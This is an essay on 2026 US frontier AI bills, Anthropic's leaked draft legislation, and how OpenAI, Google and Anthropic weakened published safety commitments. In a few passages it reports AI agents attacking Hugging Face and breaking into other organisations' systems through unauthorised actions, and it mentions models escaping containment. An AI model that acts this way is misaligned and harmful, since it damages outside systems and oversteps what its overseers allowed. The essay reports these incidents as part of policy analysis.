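Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier AI provisions as a separate bill on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, lists two more Republicans and two more Democrats as sponsors. In September the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

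The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sorts their developers into three tiers. All of them would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Very large ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO).

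An auditor under this bill would check whether a company follows its framework, while an IVO would judge whether the framework is good enough. Voluntary frameworks and SB 53 both leave that second judgement to the company. The federal bill would also let a new Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could address the thin documents Bullock complains about.

The bill requires a company to reduce catastrophic risk only until a model's expected benefits outweigh it. An IVO that expected a model to bring enormous medical benefits could therefore approve a level of risk that it would reject in a less useful model.

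Other details favour the companies. The official could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although better training methods may let companies build equally dangerous models with less computing. Declining to follow an IVO's recommendations is not among the offences that carry fines. IVOs would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the fear of losing their licence would have to keep them honest.

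The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days, during which courts could hear only constitutional claims against it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. The company could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could later go to court. Breaking an order could cost the company $10 million a day.

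In return, states would lose their power over the same subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the bill is meant to override. This preemption is much narrower than the June draft's, but it has no end date, while the earlier version would have expired after three years. If Congress passed the bill, federal law would include California's text, and California could no longer improve it.

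### Anthropic's leaked draft

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June alongside a legislative proposal called the Advanced AI Framework, Amodei (2026) argued that transparency laws were no longer enough. He wrote that these laws had made sense when nobody knew what form the risks would take, but that companies should now have to put frontier models through testing and auditing, much as aircraft makers do. He also argued that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that didn't meet high safety standards.

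On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill, based on that proposal, that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The table relies on accounts of the bill in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
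| Evaluators | Need a federal licence, which officials can revoke | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
| Harm threshold | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | The same numbers |
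| State laws overridden | Transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | The same, plus any state power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
| Updating the rules | The Commerce Department can issue and revise standards | Only Congress can |

The harm threshold came from California law, so a company, a state and two members of Congress had all settled on nearly the same text for it. The threshold is high enough that a model that helped with three separate attacks, each killing 40 people, would not meet it. Officials could act before anyone died, but only if they foresaw harm on that scale. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, noted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but warned that a more capable group of agents could have caused a catastrophe. Under either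 bill, officials would have to show that such a group would soon exist.

The two bills differ most on evaluators and on blocking. Under both, evaluators would rely on fees from the companies they judge, though Anthropic's draft would prohibit fees that depend on the result. Bullock predicted that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome checks, and TRUSTe's record with privacy seals suggests he is right.

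Under Anthropic's draft, a court deciding whether to block a model would have to decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it didn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use, and argued that it would probably make stopping a model harder than it is under existing law.

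This is also where the draft departs furthest from Amodei's June essay. An aircraft maker has to show a new plane is safe before it carries passengers. Under Anthropic's draft, a company could release its model unless the government showed the model was dangerous, and the government would have to rely heavily on an evaluator the company had chosen.

Hashim acknowledges that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act by including good provisions on companies' security and by addressing models that escape containment and the risks of AI that automates AI research. A combination of the two bills might be better than either. But Hashim thinks these gains are small next to the losses, particularly because the FRONTIER Act dated from before the summer's incidents, when strict rules had less support in Congress.

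Anthropic had reason to fear a strong blocking power. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock thought the legal basis was questionable and noted that Anthropic got no due process. The FRONTIER Act would give the same Commerce Department a similar power, but would require written reasons, time limits and a hearing. Anthropic's draft would have protected the company much better against an unfair order, but it would have given a reckless competitor the same protection.

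### Anthropic's answers to its critics

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on social media within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him at length. Cimino said the draft translated the June proposal into legislative language, and that Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices that wanted to see what such language could look like. The draft didn't include everything the company hoped to see in law.

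Cimino conceded the most on preemption, which he said should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". Anthropic would revise the wording to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He was open to discussing a lower harm threshold. He mostly defended the draft on blocking. He argued that courts can already act quickly on urgent workplace and chemical dangers, and that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse, but that the requirements for using it shouldn't be so strict that nobody ever does.

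Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, rejected the comparison. He argued that workplace hazards are limited, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He also argued that a draft isn't harmless just because it is only for discussion, since legislators would read it as Anthropic's request and start negotiating from there.

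Mowshowitz is probably right about how drafts work, since an aide who asks a company for bill text usually wants to use some of it. If Politico hadn't obtained the draft, the wording on preemption might have passed into another bill without anyone outside those offices knowing its source. Anthropic's views seem to have had some influence in the Senate that month. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, relayed a report by the Washington outlet Punchbowl that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The report relied on unnamed sources, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill.

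Amodei gave his account in the December post, after Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about legislation but people now had to judge them by their actions. 华尔街见闻 reports that Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes. The way the company put the text together made it look like a complete bill, and the preemption clause was too broad. He added that he had never read the draft because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a law. For a real bill, he said, he would have read every word twice, spent weeks in Washington and probably published the text.

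The post had drawn nearly 1.9 million views by 8 December, and many of the replies were hostile. One critic asked why the head of a private company was designing American laws, while others were angrier that he hadn't read this law.

If Amodei's account is accurate, the episode shows how a company's interests can get into legislation without anyone planning it. The company's chief executive was publicly asking for a power to block unsafe models, but the clauses his staff drafted would have made that power very hard to use against companies like theirs. Lawyers who work for a company naturally think about how a rule could hurt it, and their caution can stay in the draft if nobody senior compares it with what the company has said in public.

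### Speed limits

Amodei's more recent proposals go further than anything in the leaked draft, and Anthropic has begun to follow some of them before any legislature has acted. In September, he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and called on governments to require its competitors to accept them too. The five principles in his November essay are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the whole industry. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then, and Amodei hopes to make its other voluntary steps more formal over time.

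These steps make the proposals more credible. A company can support a duty in public and quietly oppose it in Congress, but it is harder to call embedded evaluators unworkable while hosting them in its own offices. The steps also give Anthropic a chance to shape the eventual rule, because legislators looking for an example will find the arrangement it designed. In September Amodei wanted evaluators to report incidents, help assess how models are trained, and verify that companies keep their safety commitments. The FRONTIER Act's evaluators would also judge whether those commitments are adequate, and a law that copied Anthropic's arrangement might omit that requirement.

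OpenAI is also campaigning for "speed limits", but its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, seems to mean safeguards on the most powerful systems in general, while Amodei means a limit on how fast AI may take over the work of improving AI. No existing American law contains a limit like Amodei's, and this time legislators have no long-standing company practice to copy.

The details of a law limiting the pace of AI development would decide which companies gain. Suppose the leading company's best model scores 170 on a capability measure, a competitor's scores 150, and both could improve by 20 points a year. A law that limited every company to 10 points a year would keep the competitor 20 points behind as long as both improved at the limit. A law that held all models below 180 until evaluators approved the next step would let the competitor catch up within two years. Both laws could make AI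 safer by giving evaluators more time, but only the first would protect the leader's position. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. That is a fair way to get them to agree to it, but it also means that legislators should be careful about letting the leading company write the rule.

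## Safety commitments that were weakened or withdrawn

Legislators who base a law on a company's policy can't count on the company keeping that policy. Between January 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all weakened or dropped prominent safety commitments, and Google also published one safety report later than its promises seemed to require. If companies make such commitments mainly to influence regulation, we would expect them to weaken the commitments when the threat of new rules falls, and to write escape clauses that are broad, inconspicuous and easy to use.

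### OpenAI's ban on military use

OpenAI's usage policies for customers used to prohibit activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. On 10 January 2024, OpenAI replaced the policies with a shorter version that prohibited customers from harming themselves or others. It still listed developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned the military.

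OpenAI first explained the change by saying that it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember. A few days later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, its vice president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, gave a more specific reason. She said that the old rule was essentially a blanket ban on military use, and that many people thought it excluded work that OpenAI considered worthwhile. OpenAI was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with cybersecurity tools, and was talking to the US government about preventing suicide among veterans.

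OpenAI's ban on military use was a rule for customers, and the company doesn't seem to have emphasized it to legislators. OpenAI dropped the ban when the threat of regulation was high. President Biden had signed his executive order on AI ten weeks earlier, and EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. But neither would have stopped OpenAI from working with the Pentagon, and the AI Act exempts military systems.

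OpenAI added no new safeguard to replace the old ban. That December it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril to help defend American forces against drones. The partnership went well beyond Makanju's examples, which a narrow exception to the ban could have covered.

### Google's weapons and surveillance pledges

In its AI Principles of June 2018, Google listed applications it would not pursue, including surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In the new principles, it promises human oversight and due diligence to keep its work in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but it doesn't rule out any particular product.

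In a blog post explaining the change, senior Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead it. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that supports national security. They didn't point to anything that had gone wrong with the old list.

Google had promoted this promise far more than OpenAI had promoted its military ban. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, introduced the principles in 2018 as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". In January 2020, a month before the European Commission published its first plans for regulating AI, Pichai wrote in the *Financial Times* that AI needed regulation. He cited the principles as an example of what companies could do themselves, and noted that they ruled out supporting mass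 surveillance. Google withdrew the promise five years after using it in this debate about regulation.

President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order 15 days before Google's change. Regulatory pressure was growing in Europe, however, where the AI Act's first prohibitions, including some on biometric surveillance, took effect on 2 February. On the day of its change, Google also published a stronger version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework covers severe risks from the models themselves, such as help with cyberattacks, so it does not replace a promise about which customers and products Google would refuse.

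### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its score was medium or lower after safeguards, and could develop it further only if the score was high or lower. These rules applied regardless of what other companies did.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as updated on 15 April 2025, lets the company lower its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, limiting how much its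 own safeguards could achieve.

OpenAI published a list of its safety practices for the May 2024 meeting of governments in Seoul. The list included its rule against releasing models above medium risk, with no exception for what rivals might do. By April 2025 the threat of federal regulation was low, and OpenAI had just asked the White House for protection from state laws. The EU's duties for general-purpose models were due to take effect in less than four months.

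OpenAI made additions in exchange, including reports on whether its safeguards were sufficient and new categories of risk to study. It announced the clause about rivals, but Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that its list of changes omitted a reduced duty to test versions of a model that had received further training.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google broke with its usual practice when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it didn't change the wording of any promise. In 2023 it told the White House it would publish a report on each significant new model. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, and within days it made the model free to all Gemini app users. Google published a six-page summary of its safety work on 16 April and a fuller report about two weeks later.

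Google said that the first release was "experimental", that it had tested the model beforehand, and that it would publish the documentation when it made the model generally available. General availability came only in June, so Google was early by its own definition. But this definition would let a company offer a model to millions of people for months before telling them about its risks, and the White House text contained no exception for experiments.

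Google faced little threat of regulation from Washington at the time, and nobody enforced the Seoul commitments. Google later told *TIME* that it had given Britain's AI Security Institute access to the model only after the release. Google offered nothing new in exchange for the delay. A later edition of its technical report disclosed that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, too late for any official who wanted to know before the public could use it.

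### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, contained the most demanding of these promises. It required stronger safeguards as models became more capable, in steps called AI Safety Levels. If Anthropic couldn't meet the next level in time, it promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay the release of new ones, or both. Williams and Freund, who analysed the changes for the research organisation GovAI, quote a later description of the policy as a public commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

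Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, divided the company's earlier promises into commitments and recommendations. Anthropic commits to some measures whatever its competitors do, including keeping its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse. The policy also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Protecting model weights against theft by most states was previously a commitment and became a recommendation.

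Anthropic kept two conditional promises to delay. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second applies if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, which Anthropic must then match. Neither promise applies if even one competitor has such a model without strong safety measures.

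In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The second reason was an "anti-regulatory political climate". The third was that a single company might be unable to implement the later safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND study which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

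Anthropic considered defining the later safeguards so that they would be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Williams and Freund add, as another argument for the rewrite, that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

The timing also suited Anthropic. Two weeks earlier, it had struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one and dropped the accompanying written safety case. The new risk reports may cover some of the same material.

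Trump had signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, and no federal safety law was close. But California's SB 53 had just taken effect, New York had passed the RAISE Act, and the EU was preparing to enforce its rules. SB 53 requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks, which could give them a reason to promise less, but Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties.

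### What Anthropic added

In place of its commitment to pause, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover models on sale and unreleased models that could pose significant extra risks, and must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because competitors are dangerous anyway, the report must compare the company's safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve such a report.

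Anthropic also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it can miss without breaking the policy. Anthropic had to commission a review of a risk report by outside experts only if the report covered a model above the AI research threshold and left out information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions.

Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. In their view, a company that could not meet its old standards could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use its escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But they thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without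 the reports.

A risk report is a weaker check than a promise to pause. If Anthropic had released a model after failing to meet its own conditions, anyone could have accused it of breaking its word. If it instead reports that a risk is high and defends the release, that is harder to turn into a headline, and Williams and Freund don't expect it to get the same reaction.

### Whether Anthropic had called the promise binding

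The fiercest argument about version 3.0 was over what Anthropic's staff had said about earlier versions. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects much of this argument and quotes an old exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic obviously hadn't read the policy.

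Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of this debate took place, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Most of these conversations were private, so outsiders can't check them, but Habryka's account fits Hubinger's reply and the policy's own wording.

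Hubinger says in his defence that he was describing where the lines were, and never said they wouldn't move. The distinction is real, since the policy always allowed amendments. But it would have been little use to someone deciding whether to join or support Anthropic, who needed to know whether the lines would hold once they became hard to keep. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wishes the first version hadn't given such a strong impression of a unilateral promise. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky had always been clear about this.

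Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thinks critics took Hubinger's comment out of context, but concedes that the first policy and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 presented the commitments as much more "ironclad" than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism. He also says that nobody at Anthropic had formally defined a "commitment", so there was no secret understanding that the promises were soft.

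Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn. He argued that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". That may be a good reason to change the policy, but the complaint was about how the company had described the old one. Several critics would have made the same change. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants people to hold the company accountable for making the promise.

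Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argued that Anthropic's staff had used the firm-sounding promises to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider tougher rules. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He said the aim had been to get such promises into law by showing that they worked, and asked how they had made regulation less likely.

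Nobody in the exchange named an official who had given up a stricter rule because of Anthropic's promise to pause. Ó hÉigeartaigh's charge is still plausible, since people who want a company to stop at a dangerous point may campaign less for a law if they think the company has already agreed to stop. Mowshowitz describes the policy as a compromise of this kind, in which people who cared about safety accepted that Anthropic would continue until it reached certain limits. Those people were mostly researchers and campaigners, so if the promise prevented a stricter rule, it probably did so by weakening their demand for a law, which would leave little trace in official records.

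### Later versions, and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times by July, partly in response to readers. Version 3.1 gave two ways to reach the AI research threshold. The first was for models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second was for AI to be plausibly the main cause of a doubling in the rate of progress, whether the doubling had already happened or the company expected it. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

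Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* clarified that the company could still choose to pause. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over external review, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, according to Anthropic's log. By version 3.4, in July, the policy stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy didn't require it.

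Other, smaller changes weakened commitments. Version 3.0 had promised every employee with regular clearance an unredacted copy of each risk report. By version 3.4, Anthropic promised unredacted copies only to "at least 200" employees, and lightly redacted ones to the rest. It had also replaced a requirement for separate internal reviewers with a promise to seek comprehensive internal feedback, but it had added a requirement to disclose each redaction in the public version. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

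The roadmap has had some effect even though its goals aren't binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. In February it had been only moderately confident of succeeding. Anthropic judged its own success by comparing the system with the results of its programmes that pay outsiders to find such weaknesses.

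In November Anthropic reached the new AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a securities filing of 10 November based this finding on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's research as a whole.

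The old policy would have made November much more difficult for Anthropic. Its closest equivalent to the new threshold required at least security against theft by states, which Karnofsky didn't think the company could achieve in time without pausing or nearly pausing. Anthropic might have argued that it hadn't crossed an old threshold yet, because those applied to individual models. Still, the rewrite removed a promise that could have become very hard to keep within nine months.

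Anthropic then slowed its AI development anyway. It had already stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in the summer after its models took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI had disclosed a similar pause. At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, adds that the company had postponed the main training run for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen security first.

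These pauses are awkward for both Anthropic and its critics. In June, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had argued that a pause by one company would only change who led the field, and that a credible slowdown needed several companies in several countries to stop under conditions they could verify. In November, Amodei still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted to slow it down. Critics who thought the new policy would never hold the company back have to explain why it gave up time when nobody had forced it to. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and lost something important by doing so.

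A six-week delay may not be enough to meet Amodei's condition. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, so investors apparently didn't expect the delay to do much damage. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes how Amodei also proposed legislation in the announcement. A voluntary pause gives Anthropic the same publicity as one its policy requires, but lets the company decide when to end it.

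### How the escape clauses compare

The table sets OpenAI's clause beside the successive versions of Anthropic's.

| Clause | When the company may do less | What it must do then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so poses a serious risk | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation |
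| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, and stay more careful than the rival |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Whenever it lacks a clear lead and some competitor with a comparable model is careless | Compare itself with rivals in a risk report and get approval from the board and trust, if it relies on their risks |

Anthropic's clause became broader each time, but also easier to see, because the 2024 exception was in a footnote and the 2026 one shapes the whole document. This fits neither prediction neatly, since a company that wanted to mislead officials would have kept the footnote, and one concerned only with safety would probably have kept the exception narrow. The footnote looks worse in hindsight because, as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic failed to correct people who read the promise as unconditional.

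OpenAI's clause does better on this test. It is fairly prominent, and using it would embarrass the company, which would have to announce that it was lowering its safeguards. In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report. OpenAI did not publicly invoke the clause that month, and it applied its stronger biological safeguards to a new product, ChatGPT agent. This one decision is only modest evidence that OpenAI did not write the clause as an excuse, since a company that had done so could have tried to use it then.

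Both companies' clauses are weak because they let a company go ahead on the grounds that its own contribution to the total risk is small. If five companies each added 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, each could truthfully call its share small, but together they would add about 2.5 points. OpenAI's requirement to stay more careful than the rival limits the damage, but if every company had the same clause, the others could be only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

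Neither of Google's two cases involved a formal escape clause. Its 2018 list of forbidden applications came with a note that the list might change. In the other case, Google treated the label "experimental" as an exception, but said so only after people asked for the missing report, so readers of the original promise could not have known about it.

### Four explanations for the changes

The regulatory threat is only one possible reason for these decisions. The companies may also have been responding to competition, correcting promises they had designed badly, or giving a government what it wanted.

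| Case | Threat of US federal rules | What rivals were doing | Fault the company found in the old promise | What the US government wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | High | No obvious trigger | It also excluded defensive and welfare work | Help with cybersecurity |
| Google, February 2025 | Had just fallen | Three had opened their models to defence work | None | More AI for the military |
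| Google, March 2025 | Low | Releasing new models quickly | None | No known request |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Low | DeepSeek had released a strong model with weak safeguards | It ignored rivals' conduct | Faster AI development |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Low for a year | Following close behind | Ambiguous thresholds and unreachable security | Fewer limits on military use |

Four of the five changes came after the threat of federal regulation fell in January 2025, which supports the first explanation. Google's change came soonest, 15 days later. But hardly anyone in Congress wanted to stop technology companies from selling to the Pentagon, so Google's promise not to build weapons can't have been protecting it from much federal regulation. The same is true of OpenAI's ban on military use, which the company dropped while the general threat was still high. Only the other three changes properly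 test the explanation, and all three came while the threat was low.

AI companies always have competitors, so competition could explain a weakened commitment at almost any date. It is a stronger explanation when a rival has just done something specific. Meta and Anthropic had opened their models to American defence agencies in November 2024, and OpenAI's deal with Anduril followed in December, so by February 2025 Google was giving up business that its rivals had accepted. The explanation is weaker for Anthropic, which Mowshowitz thought was arguably in the lead by early 2026. Anthropic concedes in Version 3.0 that the situation it fears, in which a careful company pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen".

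A company correcting a badly designed promise should change only about as much as the fault requires. OpenAI could have fixed its military ban by allowing cybersecurity and work for veterans, and Google named no fault in its commitment. Anthropic has the strongest case that it was correcting a bad design, since even some of its harshest critics agreed that its old policy didn't work. But ambiguous thresholds are a reason to write better ones or add a margin of safety. They alone didn't require Anthropic to give up its promise to pause, so it needed the argument about competition to justify doing so.

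It is also hard to tell whether a promise was badly designed or has become too expensive to keep. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, wrote that whenever they promise to do "an expensive safe thing later", they back out when the time comes to do it. He allowed for one exception, Hassabis's insistence on an ethics board when Google bought DeepMind, which Google then failed to honour. Anthropic's stronger safeguards against biological misuse, introduced in May 2025, look like another exception, because they were costly and the company adopted them as a precaution. In the same month, however, it narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

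Government pressure explains the two military cases better than the rest, though "demand" may be a better word, since the Pentagon was a customer offering work. Anthropic's experience in February 2026 counts against a simple version of this explanation. While Anthropic was publishing version 3.0, the Pentagon was pressing it to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, but it gave up a different promise that, as far as anyone knows, the government hadn't mentioned.

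The dates of the five changes slightly support the explanation that companies weakened their commitments because the threat of federal regulation was falling. Trump took office about halfway through the period from January 2024 to February 2026. If each change had been equally likely to fall in either half, four or more would have fallen in the second half about 19% of the time. Companies also had more promises to weaken by then, because many published their first frameworks only in 2024 and early 2025.

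The five cases aren't independent, because two involve Google, two involve OpenAI, and companies watch one another. They are also the cases that attracted attention, so they leave out promises that companies kept or strengthened during the same months. Anthropic slowed down in autumn 2026, when Congress was taking AI safety more seriously. That fits the idea that commitments follow the threat of regulation, but Anthropic's models had also just broken into other organisations' systems, which would worry a careful company regardless of what Congress was doing.

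Even the dates may be misleading, because a company can decide on a change long before publishing it. Thomas recalls that Anthropic's staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, 13 months before it appeared. That same month, Trump revoked Biden's order, and Karnofsky, who had long thought unilateral promises to pause were a mistake, began working at Anthropic full-time.

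## When a company can be held to a published promise by law

The companies that weakened their safety commitments mostly faced criticism. A published framework isn't normally a contract, because the public gives the company nothing in exchange for it, so a citizen can't sue just because a company broke its word. Anyone who wants to enforce a promise has to find a law that penalises saying one thing and doing another, or one that turns the promise into a legal duty. Four bodies of law come closest to doing either.

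| Law | Who can enforce it | What they have to show | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer protection | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), or states under their own laws | A statement likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | An order to stop; fines under many state laws |
| US securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | A false or misleading statement that would matter to a reasonable investor, and in many cases intent | Damages or penalties |
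| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | The company broke its own framework or made a false statement about it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The company broke the Act, with the code of practice as a guide to what the Act requires | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Misleading consumers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a company's representation or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

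How easily a regulator can prove that a company broke its promise depends on the wording. Anthropic's scaling policy, as of July 2026, says that in some situations the company "would strongly consider pausing". If Anthropic went ahead in such a situation, the FTC would have to prove that nobody had strongly considered stopping, and the company could defeat the case with the minutes of one meeting. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework said that "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". If OpenAI had released a model with a post-mitigation score of "high", anyone could have seen the contradiction.

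Even the OpenAI sentence would not guarantee a successful claim. It is partly a promise, and a company that sincerely makes a promise and later changes its mind hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. The FTC would have a much better case if OpenAI had kept the sentence on its website after it stopped following the rule. OpenAI removed the rule in April 2025, so later releases can't break it.

A promise can also be precise but immaterial. Anthropic's promise to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees is easy to check, but few people choose a chatbot on that basis. The FTC presumes that safety claims are material, which would help it challenge a company's claim that a product won't harm its user. It is less clear how the presumption would apply to a promise about catastrophes that would mostly hurt people who aren't customers.

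The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital rights group, tried this route against OpenAI in October 2024. Its complaint, *In re OpenAI* (2024), asked the FTC to investigate the company for unfair and deceptive practices, obtain an injunction and make it give up some of its gains. EPIC (2024) contrasted OpenAI's claim to advance "safe and beneficial" AI with what EPIC considered a complete lack of evidence that the products met basic standards. "Safe and beneficial" is closer to Anthropic's sentence than to OpenAI's rule about scores, so it was a weak basis for a deception claim. EPIC also measured OpenAI against the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and President Biden's executive order on AI. The blueprint was never binding, and President Trump revoked the order three months after the complaint.

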